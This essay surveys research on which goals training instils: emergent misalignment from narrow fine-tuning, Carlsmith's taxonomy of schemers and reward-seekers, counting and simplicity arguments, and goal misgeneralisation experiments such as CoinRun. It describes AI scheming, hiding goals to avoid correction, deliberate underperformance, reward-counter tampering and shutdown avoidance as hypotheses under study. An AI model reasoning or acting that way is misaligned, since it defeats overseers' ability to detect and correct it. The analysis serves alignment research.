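Fine-tuned language models have provided evidence about which of two general rules training selects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Its answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not show it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was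 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for interesting behaviour, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The fine-tuning data fit both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and a broad rule such as "be malicious". *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* made broad misalignment easier to study by replacing the code with new datasets of harmful advice. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and coherent answers 99 per cent of the time, compared with 6 and 69 per cent for earlier models. Even a model with half a billion weights showed the effect. A critic objected that clean replications of the original code experiment in one Qwen model had reached only 4 to 6 per cent, and that the much higher headline rates depended on selected questions.

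*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* compares the two rules directly. The researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, which produced a broadly misaligned model. To get a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions, they added a penalty on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original one, measured on similar questions from other fields. They also tried to get the same result by mixing in good advice from those fields:

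| Fine-tuning | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice elsewhere | under 5% | 0% |

So a narrow solution exists, but neither ordinary fine-tuning nor mixing in good examples produced it. When a sixth of the mixture was bad medical advice, the model became broadly misaligned, and with less than that, it learned neither rule well.

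The researchers then compared the training loss of the narrow and general solutions for three kinds of fine-tuning: a single vector added to the model's internal activations, a small adapter and a larger one. Adapters are sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. The researchers scaled each solution to find the size, or norm, at which it best fitted the bad medical advice. In all three cases the general solution reached a lower loss, typically at a smaller norm.

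The general solution was also more stable. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned weights $x$ with $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$, where $y$ is random noise perpendicular to $x$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this scales the original weights to 99.5 per cent of their size and adds a tenth as much noise. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's. When they removed the KL penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model became broadly misaligned again.

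These results resemble minimum-norm selection, but the general solution also had a lower loss, so the experiment doesn't show how training chooses between models with exactly the same loss. The return to the general solution suggests that the narrow one was never at a minimum of the ordinary training loss, and that only the penalty had held it in place.

Surprisingly, a broadly malicious model is better at giving bad medical advice than a model that is malicious only on medical questions. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that this is because the narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and occasional failures raise the logarithmic loss sharply. For example, if the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6, its loss is 0.51. If the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.7 on 95 per cent of questions but only 0.01 on the rest, its average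 probability is higher, at 0.67, but so is its loss, at 0.57. A commenter doubted this explanation, since language models are good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. He suggested that training might reach a good version of a simple rule sooner. Another commenter noted that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, which may be easier to learn than the same instruction with a condition attached. The post contains no direct experimental evidence for any of these explanations.

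A small change in the weights can also produce a large change in behaviour. The general solution usually had the smaller norm, but its KL divergence from the original chat model was about twice that of the narrow solution, even on medical questions. An inductive bias towards small weight changes therefore does not guarantee that fine-tuning will leave a model's other behaviour unchanged.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) found emergent misalignment under a range of conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and traced it to internal features that correspond to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona". If pretraining has already taught a model to represent malicious characters, a small amount of fine-tuning may be enough to bring one out, much as a starting point of (4, 0) determined which rule the maze agent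 learned. The same mechanism might help developers, since training on a modest amount of good behaviour could bring out a generally good character.

### Replications and corrections

Some early evidence that a misaligned model was very easy to repair seemed to support this hope, but the result depended largely on the length of the training answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, made Qwen2.5-14B broadly misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then fine-tuned it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples appeared to realign it, and further risky advice no longer had much effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the realigned model again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, but concluded that its strength depends heavily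 on superficial features of the data.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a larger replication with insecure code. The effect replicated in GPT-4o, where misaligned answers rose by 13.4 percentage points on their own test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. They then fine-tuned 12 open models twice each, with different random seeds, and compared every insecure-code model with one fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect. Narrow fine-tuning therefore doesn't always cause broad misalignment. These results don't contradict the finding in a model with half a billion weights, because that model was fine-tuned on harmful advice instead of insecure code.

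Schreiber and Goldstein also found that, on average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill at the last checkpoint before broad misalignment became statistically detectable. In one DeepSeek run, this checkpoint came after 8 of 40 steps. As in grokking, the models' behaviour on other inputs kept changing after they had learned most of the task, but here it got worse. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, but the average covers only seven runs, and in one of them the model had learned just 75 per cent of the skill at that checkpoint.

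Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment rose as the training loss fell in most of their combinations of model and dataset. They also varied the learning rate in several ways while fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice, hoping that some runs would reach a different solution. No run was meaningfully better aligned than another with a similar or higher training loss. This fits the finding that the narrow solution is hard to reach. However, all the runs may have ended in the same region of the loss landscape, and the search covered only one model and one dataset in detail.

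Stopping early may hide the broad rule rather than prevent the model from learning it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests with adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek model behaved much like the one fine-tuned on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard* similarly reports that some models trained with a weak KL penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. Only a stronger penalty removed this effect.

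*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three other proposed remedies. All three reduced or eliminated misaligned answers on the standard test questions, but contextual triggers could still bring out the misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), these triggers included harmless prompts.

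## Which goals fit a perfect training record

The contextual triggers in the last section show that models with different dispositions can have the same clean test record. For a model capable enough to have goals, we can list the kinds of goal that would produce a perfect score and consider what each would lead the model to do after training.

### Four goals with the same score

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the example of an AI that training rewards for collecting gold coins, in an environment where coins are the only gold things. An episode is the stretch of time over which training pushes the AI to score well. Four kinds of AI would get a perfect score:

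- A coin-seeker wants gold coins, which is the goal that the reward specifies. Carlsmith calls it a "training saint".
- A gold-seeker wants gold things in general. This is goal misgeneralisation, as with the red-seeking agent in the maze.
- A reward-seeker wants a high score on the episode for its own sake. It understands that it is in training, and collects coins because they raise the score.
- A schemer wants something unrelated, such as as many paperclips as possible over all time. It collects coins because it expects a good record to bring power later, to itself or to other AIs. The deceptively aligned model discussed earlier is a schemer that complies so that training won't change its goal.

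Real models may mix these motives. The pure types behave differently in new situations:

| Type | In training | Gold cupcakes are easier to get, but only coins score | Nobody is scoring, and the AI knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | collects coins | collects coins | collects coins |
| Gold-seeker | collects coins | collects cupcakes | collects gold things |
| Reward-seeker | collects coins | collects coins | depends on what it counts as reward |
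| Schemer | collects coins | collects coins | collects coins until it sees a good chance to do otherwise |

The reward-seeker's entry in the last column is vague because "reward" can mean several things. An AI that wants the reward it will actually receive might try to get its episode included in training. One that wants to act in a way that would score well if anyone checked keeps collecting coins. Carlsmith thinks many such questions are still open and that experiments would settle them better than speculation.

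### Telling them apart

The cupcakes expose the gold-seeker but none of the others. To find a reward-seeker, Carlsmith suggests an "honest test", in which revealing its goal is the AI's best option. Developers could give the AI control of the counter that records its score, along with convincing evidence that they won't change the number back. A reward-seeker would then set the counter to the maximum, while a coin-seeker would have no use for it and keep collecting coins.

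The test only works if the AI believes the developers, which is less likely if they have tried to trick it elsewhere. If they respond to the result by simply training the AI not to touch the counter, it may learn to tamper only when it thinks nobody will find out.

A schemer can pass both tests by doing what a coin-seeker would do. Developers could offer it a secure computing cluster to use as it likes, but they don't know what it wants, and it may prefer to wait. Suppose it could produce 1 unit of what it wants on the cluster, but thinks staying hidden gives it a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 units later. Hiding is then worth 10 units on average, so it leaves the cluster alone and collects coins.

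A schemer might also fail on purpose to hide how capable it is. Carlsmith imagines asking an AI to break into a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. Anyone can check whether the banana is there, so a reward-seeker does its best, but a schemer might hold back. People would realize the failure was deliberate only if they had other evidence that the AI could have succeeded. In training, such a failure would lower the schemer's reward, so a schemer with a literally perfect record has never held back on a scored task.

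So no behavioural test can identify the coin-seeker with certainty, because a careful enough schemer would get the same results. Developers would need evidence from inside the model, or a fake opportunity that the schemer mistakes for a real one. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to recognise many such traps.

### The counting argument

A coin-seeker, a gold-seeker and a reward-seeker each need a fairly specific goal. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since an AI that wants paperclips, staples or happiness over all time has the same reason to collect coins. Schemers therefore account for far more of the goals that earn a perfect score. According to the counting argument, training will for this reason probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

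*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. The dispute is mostly about whether there is such a reason.

The argument also assumes that compliance is a good way to gain power, which isn't obvious. Training continues to adjust a schemer after it starts to comply, and may change its goal. A schemer that wants paperclips would get the same score as one that wants staples, so the score wouldn't keep the goal from drifting from one to the other. If its goal might drift, an AI that cares only about paperclips gains less by complying. Carlsmith discusses other reasons to comply, such as cooperation between AIs with different goals, but finds several of them more speculative.

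Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a related result about shutdown. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Assuming that the agent learns a goal from this set, they show that it is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome and avoiding it leaves a choice of nine others, none of which occurred in training. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, the agent avoids shutdown 90 per cent of the time. But developers try to make these chances unequal, for instance by training the agent to accept shutdown in other situations, and the 90 per cent figure holds only if that training has no effect in the new situation.

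Carlsmith doesn't fully accept the simple version of the counting argument, which he calls "strict", because it treats every individual goal as equally likely. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner by counting restaurants. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is weak evidence of where he went.

Large ratios can also be easier to overcome than they look. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. A preference for non-schemers equivalent to 100 steps of training would cancel the ratio, and a large run may have more than a million steps. But if all the goals earn exactly the same reward, that preference can't come from the reward alone and would have to come from the training method's inductive bias.

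Carlsmith is persuaded by a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer that scores well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody gives a good reason why training would avoid it. His gut estimate is about a 25 per cent chance of scheming in a model that is goal-directed, understands its situation, performs somewhat above human level, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks.

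### The same count applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training data can do almost anything on other inputs. There are far more functions of the second kind, so by this reasoning training should produce one of them.

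One example is a network learning to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of functions that get all 992 training problems right has more than 430 million digits, and the share of them that also get over half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. On average, a function that fits the training data gets about one new problem in 20,000 right. Real networks trained on this task, however, do generalise to new problems.

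Training can also produce the bad networks. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained classifiers to do badly on held-out data. These classifiers fitted the training set almost perfectly but were right less than 53 per cent of the time on test data, where guessing would give 50. Many of them had weights close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5 per cent, so ordinary training reached a good solution despite passing close to many bad ones.

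Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, under which every possibility gets the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If the only possibilities are "schemer" and "not a schemer", each gets 50 per cent. If we list a million long-term goals for schemers and three other goals, a schemer is almost certain. Belrose and Pope think the hazy version has the same fault, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

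They also doubt that an AI has a goal that training could set separately from the rest of its behaviour. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the system would pick one that fools the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrators into cancelling all future operations. The example gives a good reason not to infer a far-reaching goal from an internal score. Carlsmith starts by assuming that the model makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, so part of the disagreement is about whether training will produce such models at all.

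### What to count, and with what weights

According to the discussion of the essay, Evan Hubinger answers that Belrose and Pope's parody counts the wrong things. Training sets a network's weights, and a simple function corresponds to many more weight settings than a complicated one, so counting weight settings can predict that networks generalise.

As a rough calculation, suppose each program has probability $2^{-b}$, where $b$ is its length in bits. Storing the answers to 992 addition problems takes about 14,200 bits, since each answer is one of 19,999 possible values. If a program that adds properly takes 1,000 bits, it is about $2^{13,200}$ times as probable as any one program that stores the answers. It is also more probable than the combined total for all programs that store these answers and answer other problems arbitrarily, because each arbitrary choice makes a program longer and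 therefore less probable.

A schemer doesn't need to store any answers, because it works them out in the same way as a coin-seeker. Suppose that both need the same machinery for planning, that specifying gold coins as the goal takes $h$ bits, and that the reasoning that leads from an unrelated goal to compliance takes $s$ extra bits. Each particular schemer also needs bits to specify its own goal, but when we add up the probabilities of all the schemers, the number of possible goals makes up for this cost. The odds are then roughly

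$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{coin-seeker})} \approx 2^{\,h-s}$$

If the AI has a million equally accessible concepts, picking out one of them takes about 20 bits:

| Bits to specify the intended goal, $h$ | Extra bits for scheming, $s$ | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | about 1,000 to 1 for a schemer |
| 20 | 40 | about 1,000,000 to 1 for a coin-seeker |
| 8 | 10 | 4 to 1 for a coin-seeker |

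A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made the general point that counting and simplicity arguments amount to the same thing. The more possible goals there are, the more information it takes to specify one of them. He also thought that the extra reasoning shouldn't count for much against scheming in a very capable AI, since we already assume it can make long-term plans. But an AI that can plan doesn't necessarily use that ability to deceive on every task, so $s$ may still be well above zero.

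Another participant asked what counting goals still contributes once they have unequal weights. The chance of winning a lottery depends on the number of tickets only because every ticket has the same chance. Someone answered that one can still count by multiplying the number of goals of each kind by their relative probability. That is correct, but then most of the work is finding the probabilities.

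In my judgement — no, on balance, the strict argument fails, and the overfitting example is enough to refute it.

Equal weights would imply that networks never generalise, which is false, but the example doesn't refute a weighted version of the argument. A schemer does well on fresh data from the training source, and so do the other three types, so ordinary networks' success on test data is evidence only against memorisation. There is still a reason to take scheming seriously, but no reliable estimate of how likely it is. Both 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent depend on guesses about quantities like $h$ and $s$, which nobody has measured.

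Belrose and Pope offer reasons to think that $s$ is large. They argue, for example, that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning are hard to implement. This argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because each written step can build on the last.

### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which ranks motivations by how well they cause the behaviour that training selects and by how likely they were before that selection began.

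*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, explains how to apply the model. The first step is to draw a diagram of the consequences of an AI's actions. In the coin example, picking up a coin raises the score, the score leads to an update, and the update strengthens whatever part of the AI's computation led it to pick up the coin, which gives that part more influence on what the AI does in deployment. The next step is to assess, for each possible motivation, how much the actions it produces in training increase its influence in deployment.

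Three groups of motivations do well by this standard. "Fitness-seekers" want the influence itself or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. "Schemers" want the influence as a means to something else. "Kludges" want a mix of things from earlier in the chain that happens to fit the training tasks, such as passing particular tests and flattering the user. The best motivations in all three groups produce the same behaviour in training.

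The follow-up gives no formula, but a toy version shows how the two parts combine. Let $\pi_i$ be the initial share of motivation $i$ and $R_i$ its average reward per round, and suppose that after $n$ rounds its share is proportional to

$$\pi_i R_i^{\,n}$$

Suppose the prior gives the coin-seeker a share of 60 per cent, the gold-seeker 30, the reward-seeker 8 and the schemer 2. If scoring is flawless and there are only coins to collect, all four earn a reward of 1 in every round. Their shares never change, so the ranking depends entirely on the prior.

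Now suppose the scoring sometimes rewards the wrong act. In one round in 100, the only thing to collect is a chocolate coin in yellow foil, which the sensor counts as gold. The coin-seeker and the gold-seeker can tell that it isn't gold, so they leave it and earn nothing. The reward-seeker and the schemer know what the sensor counts, and take it:

| Type | Flawless scoring, any number of rounds | Faulty scoring, 100 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
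|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | 60% | 51% | 4% | 0.03% |
| Gold-seeker | 30% | 26% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Reward-seeker | 8% | 19% | 76% | 80% |
| Schemer | 2% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The reward-seeker overtakes the coin-seeker after about 200 rounds. It stays four times as common as the schemer because both always get full reward. If the schemer's extra reasoning lowered its reward by 0.1 per cent, its share after 1,000 rounds would be about 8 per cent instead of 20. Carlsmith hopes developers can make this reduction larger, for example by putting models under more time pressure.

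In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, Anders and Alex compare AIs that want reward only within an episode with AIs that also want it afterwards. They think reinforcement learning favours the first kind, which they consider most likely. The state of the model before reinforcement learning might favour the second kind, which could survive if the selection against it is weak. The difference matters for safety because, as Carlsmith points out, if a takeover would take at least six months to prepare, an AI that wants reward only within a shorter episode has no reason to help with it.

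The toy version assumes that the four motivations compete and are all present from the start, whereas gradient descent changes one set of weights and can create new motivations or blend old ones. According to the follow-up, the model itself also ignores how an AI's own reflection affects its motivations, even though reflection might turn out to be their main cause. The follow-up also predicts that motivations will keep changing in deployment, particularly if AIs gain better memory and ways to communicate.

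### Errors in the scoring

The chocolate coins are an example of a more general argument. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that people who rate answers make mistakes, some of them predictable. If raters tend to prefer an agreeable answer to a sincere one, a model that predicts their ratings scores higher than a model that is always sincere. Only models that fit the scoring process, mistakes included, then reach the exact minimum of the loss. A perfect record would be evidence that an AI doesn't have the intended goal, since an AI that pursued that goal competently would have lost some points.

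Such an AI is aligned with the training objective but not with what people want. It is even unclear whether the goal the reward specifies here is gold coins or whatever the sensor counts. Carlsmith defines the specified goal roughly as what training would reward in a wide range of situations if nobody tampered with the scoring, and he doubts that there is always a single such goal.

The argument applies only to errors that a model can predict. If the sensor randomly missed one coin in 100, all four types would lose the same reward on average and their shares wouldn't change. With fixed labels, a model can still reach zero training loss by memorising the random errors, as the image classifiers did. The model must also be able to recognise the error. A coin-seeker that mistook chocolate coins for real ones would take them and get full reward, so it would score higher than a coin-seeker that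 could tell them apart.

A model can fit the errors in its training signal without wanting reward. If the signal mistakenly rewards chocolate coins as well as gold coins, a model that wants both also gets a perfect score. Whether this patchwork goal is simpler than wanting reward depends on how many kinds of error there are. If each exception takes 20 bits to specify, and a motivation to do whatever scores well takes 200 bits more than a desire for gold coins, the patchwork goal is shorter only when there are fewer than 10 exceptions. Large training runs may contain thousands of kinds of error, but a model has to fit all of them only if it reaches the minimum training loss.

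This difference matters after training. The follow-up on behavioural selection warns against treating all cheating on tests as evidence of the same motive. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, including ones not seen in training. A kludge would probably repeat the tricks it had learned and be much less likely to try a new one.

### The head start from pretraining

The main counter-argument is that a language model already has a concept of the intended goal before reward training starts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as learning to simulate many characters, and later training as bringing out and refining one of them, the assistant. If helpful and honest characters are common in the pretraining text, selecting one may take few bits, which would make $h$ small in the formula above.

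Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly argues that broad training narrows the range of likely misgeneralisations. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, explaining that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm.

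This shows that the model understands the intended goal, but a reward-seeker or a schemer with the same knowledge would give the same answer. Pretraining also teaches a model about raters, test scores and rewards, which makes goals involving them easier to represent too. Carlsmith notes that both schemers and non-schemers need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. The persona account gives a better reason for hope, because it concerns which character drives the model's behaviour as well as what the model knows. But it also suggests that if the scoring rewards cheating, training might bring out a character who cheats in other ways, much as training on bad medical advice brought out a broadly malicious one.

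In the toy version, pretraining can give the coin-seeker a temporary head start. If the coin-seeker begins 1,000 times as common as the reward-seeker and the sensor is wrong in one round in 100, the reward-seeker catches up after about 690 rounds. If the sensor is wrong in only one round in 100,000, catching up takes about 690,000 rounds. Developers who correct the errors, or who stop training well before the loss reaches its exact minimum, may therefore keep a goal that further training on the same faulty scores would remove.

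## Experiments in which the learned goal and the training objective come apart

Several experiments have tested which goal a trained agent learned. Researchers train the agent until it scores well, then put it in a new environment where the goals that could explain its score lead to different actions.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, must avoid monsters and other obstacles, and gets a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. With enough training levels and training time, standard algorithms learned to play almost optimally on all levels of this kind.

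In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that simply heads right earn the same reward.

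An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

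In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that their agent's reward hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so it may have had a weak preference for the coin as well as a strong one for going right.

The agent might have learned to go to the end wall rather than to go right, since the coin always lay next to that wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. Their training method also uses a second network output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The part of the system that chooses actions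 had therefore learned to go right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

None of this shows that the agent plans or represents a goal internally, and Langosco and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated mesa-optimisation. They use a behavioural definition instead. Let $\tau$ be the path an agent takes, $R$ a possible reward function and $d$ a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. They compare

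$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

where $\eta$ is a prior probability. If the agent earns little reward in the new environment but the first number is larger on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. They tried this on paths that they had constructed in a small grid. For a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, the first number was about 8 million times the second. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the method gave only a 7 per cent probability that the agent was pursuing a goal. The calculation is feasible in a grid with a few hundred squares, but Langosco and colleagues say that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

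### How often the coin has to move

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to it in the test levels, and randomising more levels helped further. If an agent that only runs right hits a randomly placed coin about half the time, it misses the reward in about 1 per cent of all training levels. A difference in training reward of about 1 per cent therefore seems to have been enough to favour the intended goal.

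Shah and colleagues got a similar result by varying the coin's position only within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level during training. The agent then went to coins anywhere in the level, so the intended goal carried over to situations it had not seen in training, such as coins near the start or in the middle.

An agent can also keep using a cue after it has stopped being reliable. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An exact optimiser would have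 gone to the cheese as soon as the corner stopped being a perfect guide, so these agents had also fallen short of the training objective.

Developers can't vary a feature in training unless they have thought of it. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, tried to get around this with a proprietary method. Their agent explored 50 test levels without receiving any reward and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures, and the agent then trained further on its own estimate of the reward. It got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. A cautious version, which pursued the average of both hypotheses without a person's help, got it in 65.42 per cent. The method did better than standard training, but it needed access to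 levels of the new kind.

### Keys, monsters and trees

In CoinRun, the learned goal and the training objective coincide exactly during training. In other cases, the wrong goal often earns slightly less reward even in training, but the difference is too small for training to remove that goal.

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze with keys and chests. The agent needed a key to open each chest and was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth collecting every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

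*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game and classifies its levels by whether they distinguish the two goals. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them a little too early but still opens chests, so the level hardly distinguishes it from an agent that only wants chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys usually makes long detours.

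Even then, the detours may only delay the reward. Langosco and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. An agent that opened three chests after 20, 40 and 60 steps would earn a total discounted reward of 2.88. If it first spent 200 steps collecting spare keys, it would earn 2.36, or 18 per cent less. If it never opened the chests, it would earn nothing.

Shah and colleagues describe a game in which an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. They trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around and shields are more urgent than apples. In episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroy all the monsters, after which shields are useless. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields anyway and got fewer apples than agents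 trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The 25-step episodes contained some evidence against the goal of collecting shields, since apples earned points and shields never did, but an agent that preferred shields still scored well in them.

Another of their agents caused the distribution shift itself. It earned a point for every tree it chopped down, in an environment that never reset, and it kept learning as it went. New trees grew faster when more trees were left:

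| Trees left | Chance of a new tree per step |
|---|---|
| 9 | 29% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.0001% |

At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always raised its reward, so its record fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Then it became good enough to cut down every tree in most copies of the environment. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave some trees standing, and both the trees and the reward recovered. In a second version, the researchers set the growth rate to exactly zero once no trees were left, and the trees never came back. The first version meets Christiano's low-stakes condition fairly well because the agent could learn from the mistake, but the second does not.

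Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples give little information about how common such failures are.

### Which feature the agent follows

If several features fit the training data, inductive bias determines which one the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to go to a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. The training reward fit either goal, so this was a mistake only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

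In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. In some runs, the maze also contained a distractor, an object that didn't affect the reward. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for every pair. The tests included a colour and two shapes that had never been a goal in training.

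The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the agent picks the first over the second 73 per cent of the time and over the third 88 per cent. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73 per cent of the time. The training reward did not depend on choosing consistently between pairs of unfamiliar objects.

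Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas colour had mattered more with the yellow gem. The cross was the strongest feature. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red things, but an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, and the walls of the maze were also black. The type of network, the set of objects and the walls can therefore affect which goal an agent learns.

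Agents also kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue things and diamonds afterwards. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage made the agent value that feature more, and the agent learned much less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model of training. In its simplest form, every feature has a value, an object is worth the sum of its features' values, and training on a goal raises its features equally until the goal reaches a fixed worth $c$. If $\varphi$ is a list with a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature, a stage of training changes the values $w$ to

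$$w + \frac{c - \varphi\cdot w}{\|\varphi\|^2}\,\varphi$$

This is the closest set of values that makes the goal worth $c$, the same rule that gradient descent followed in the linear maze agent. With $c = 1$ and all values starting at zero, three training histories that end with a red cross give:

| Training | Red | Cross | Blue | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
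| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

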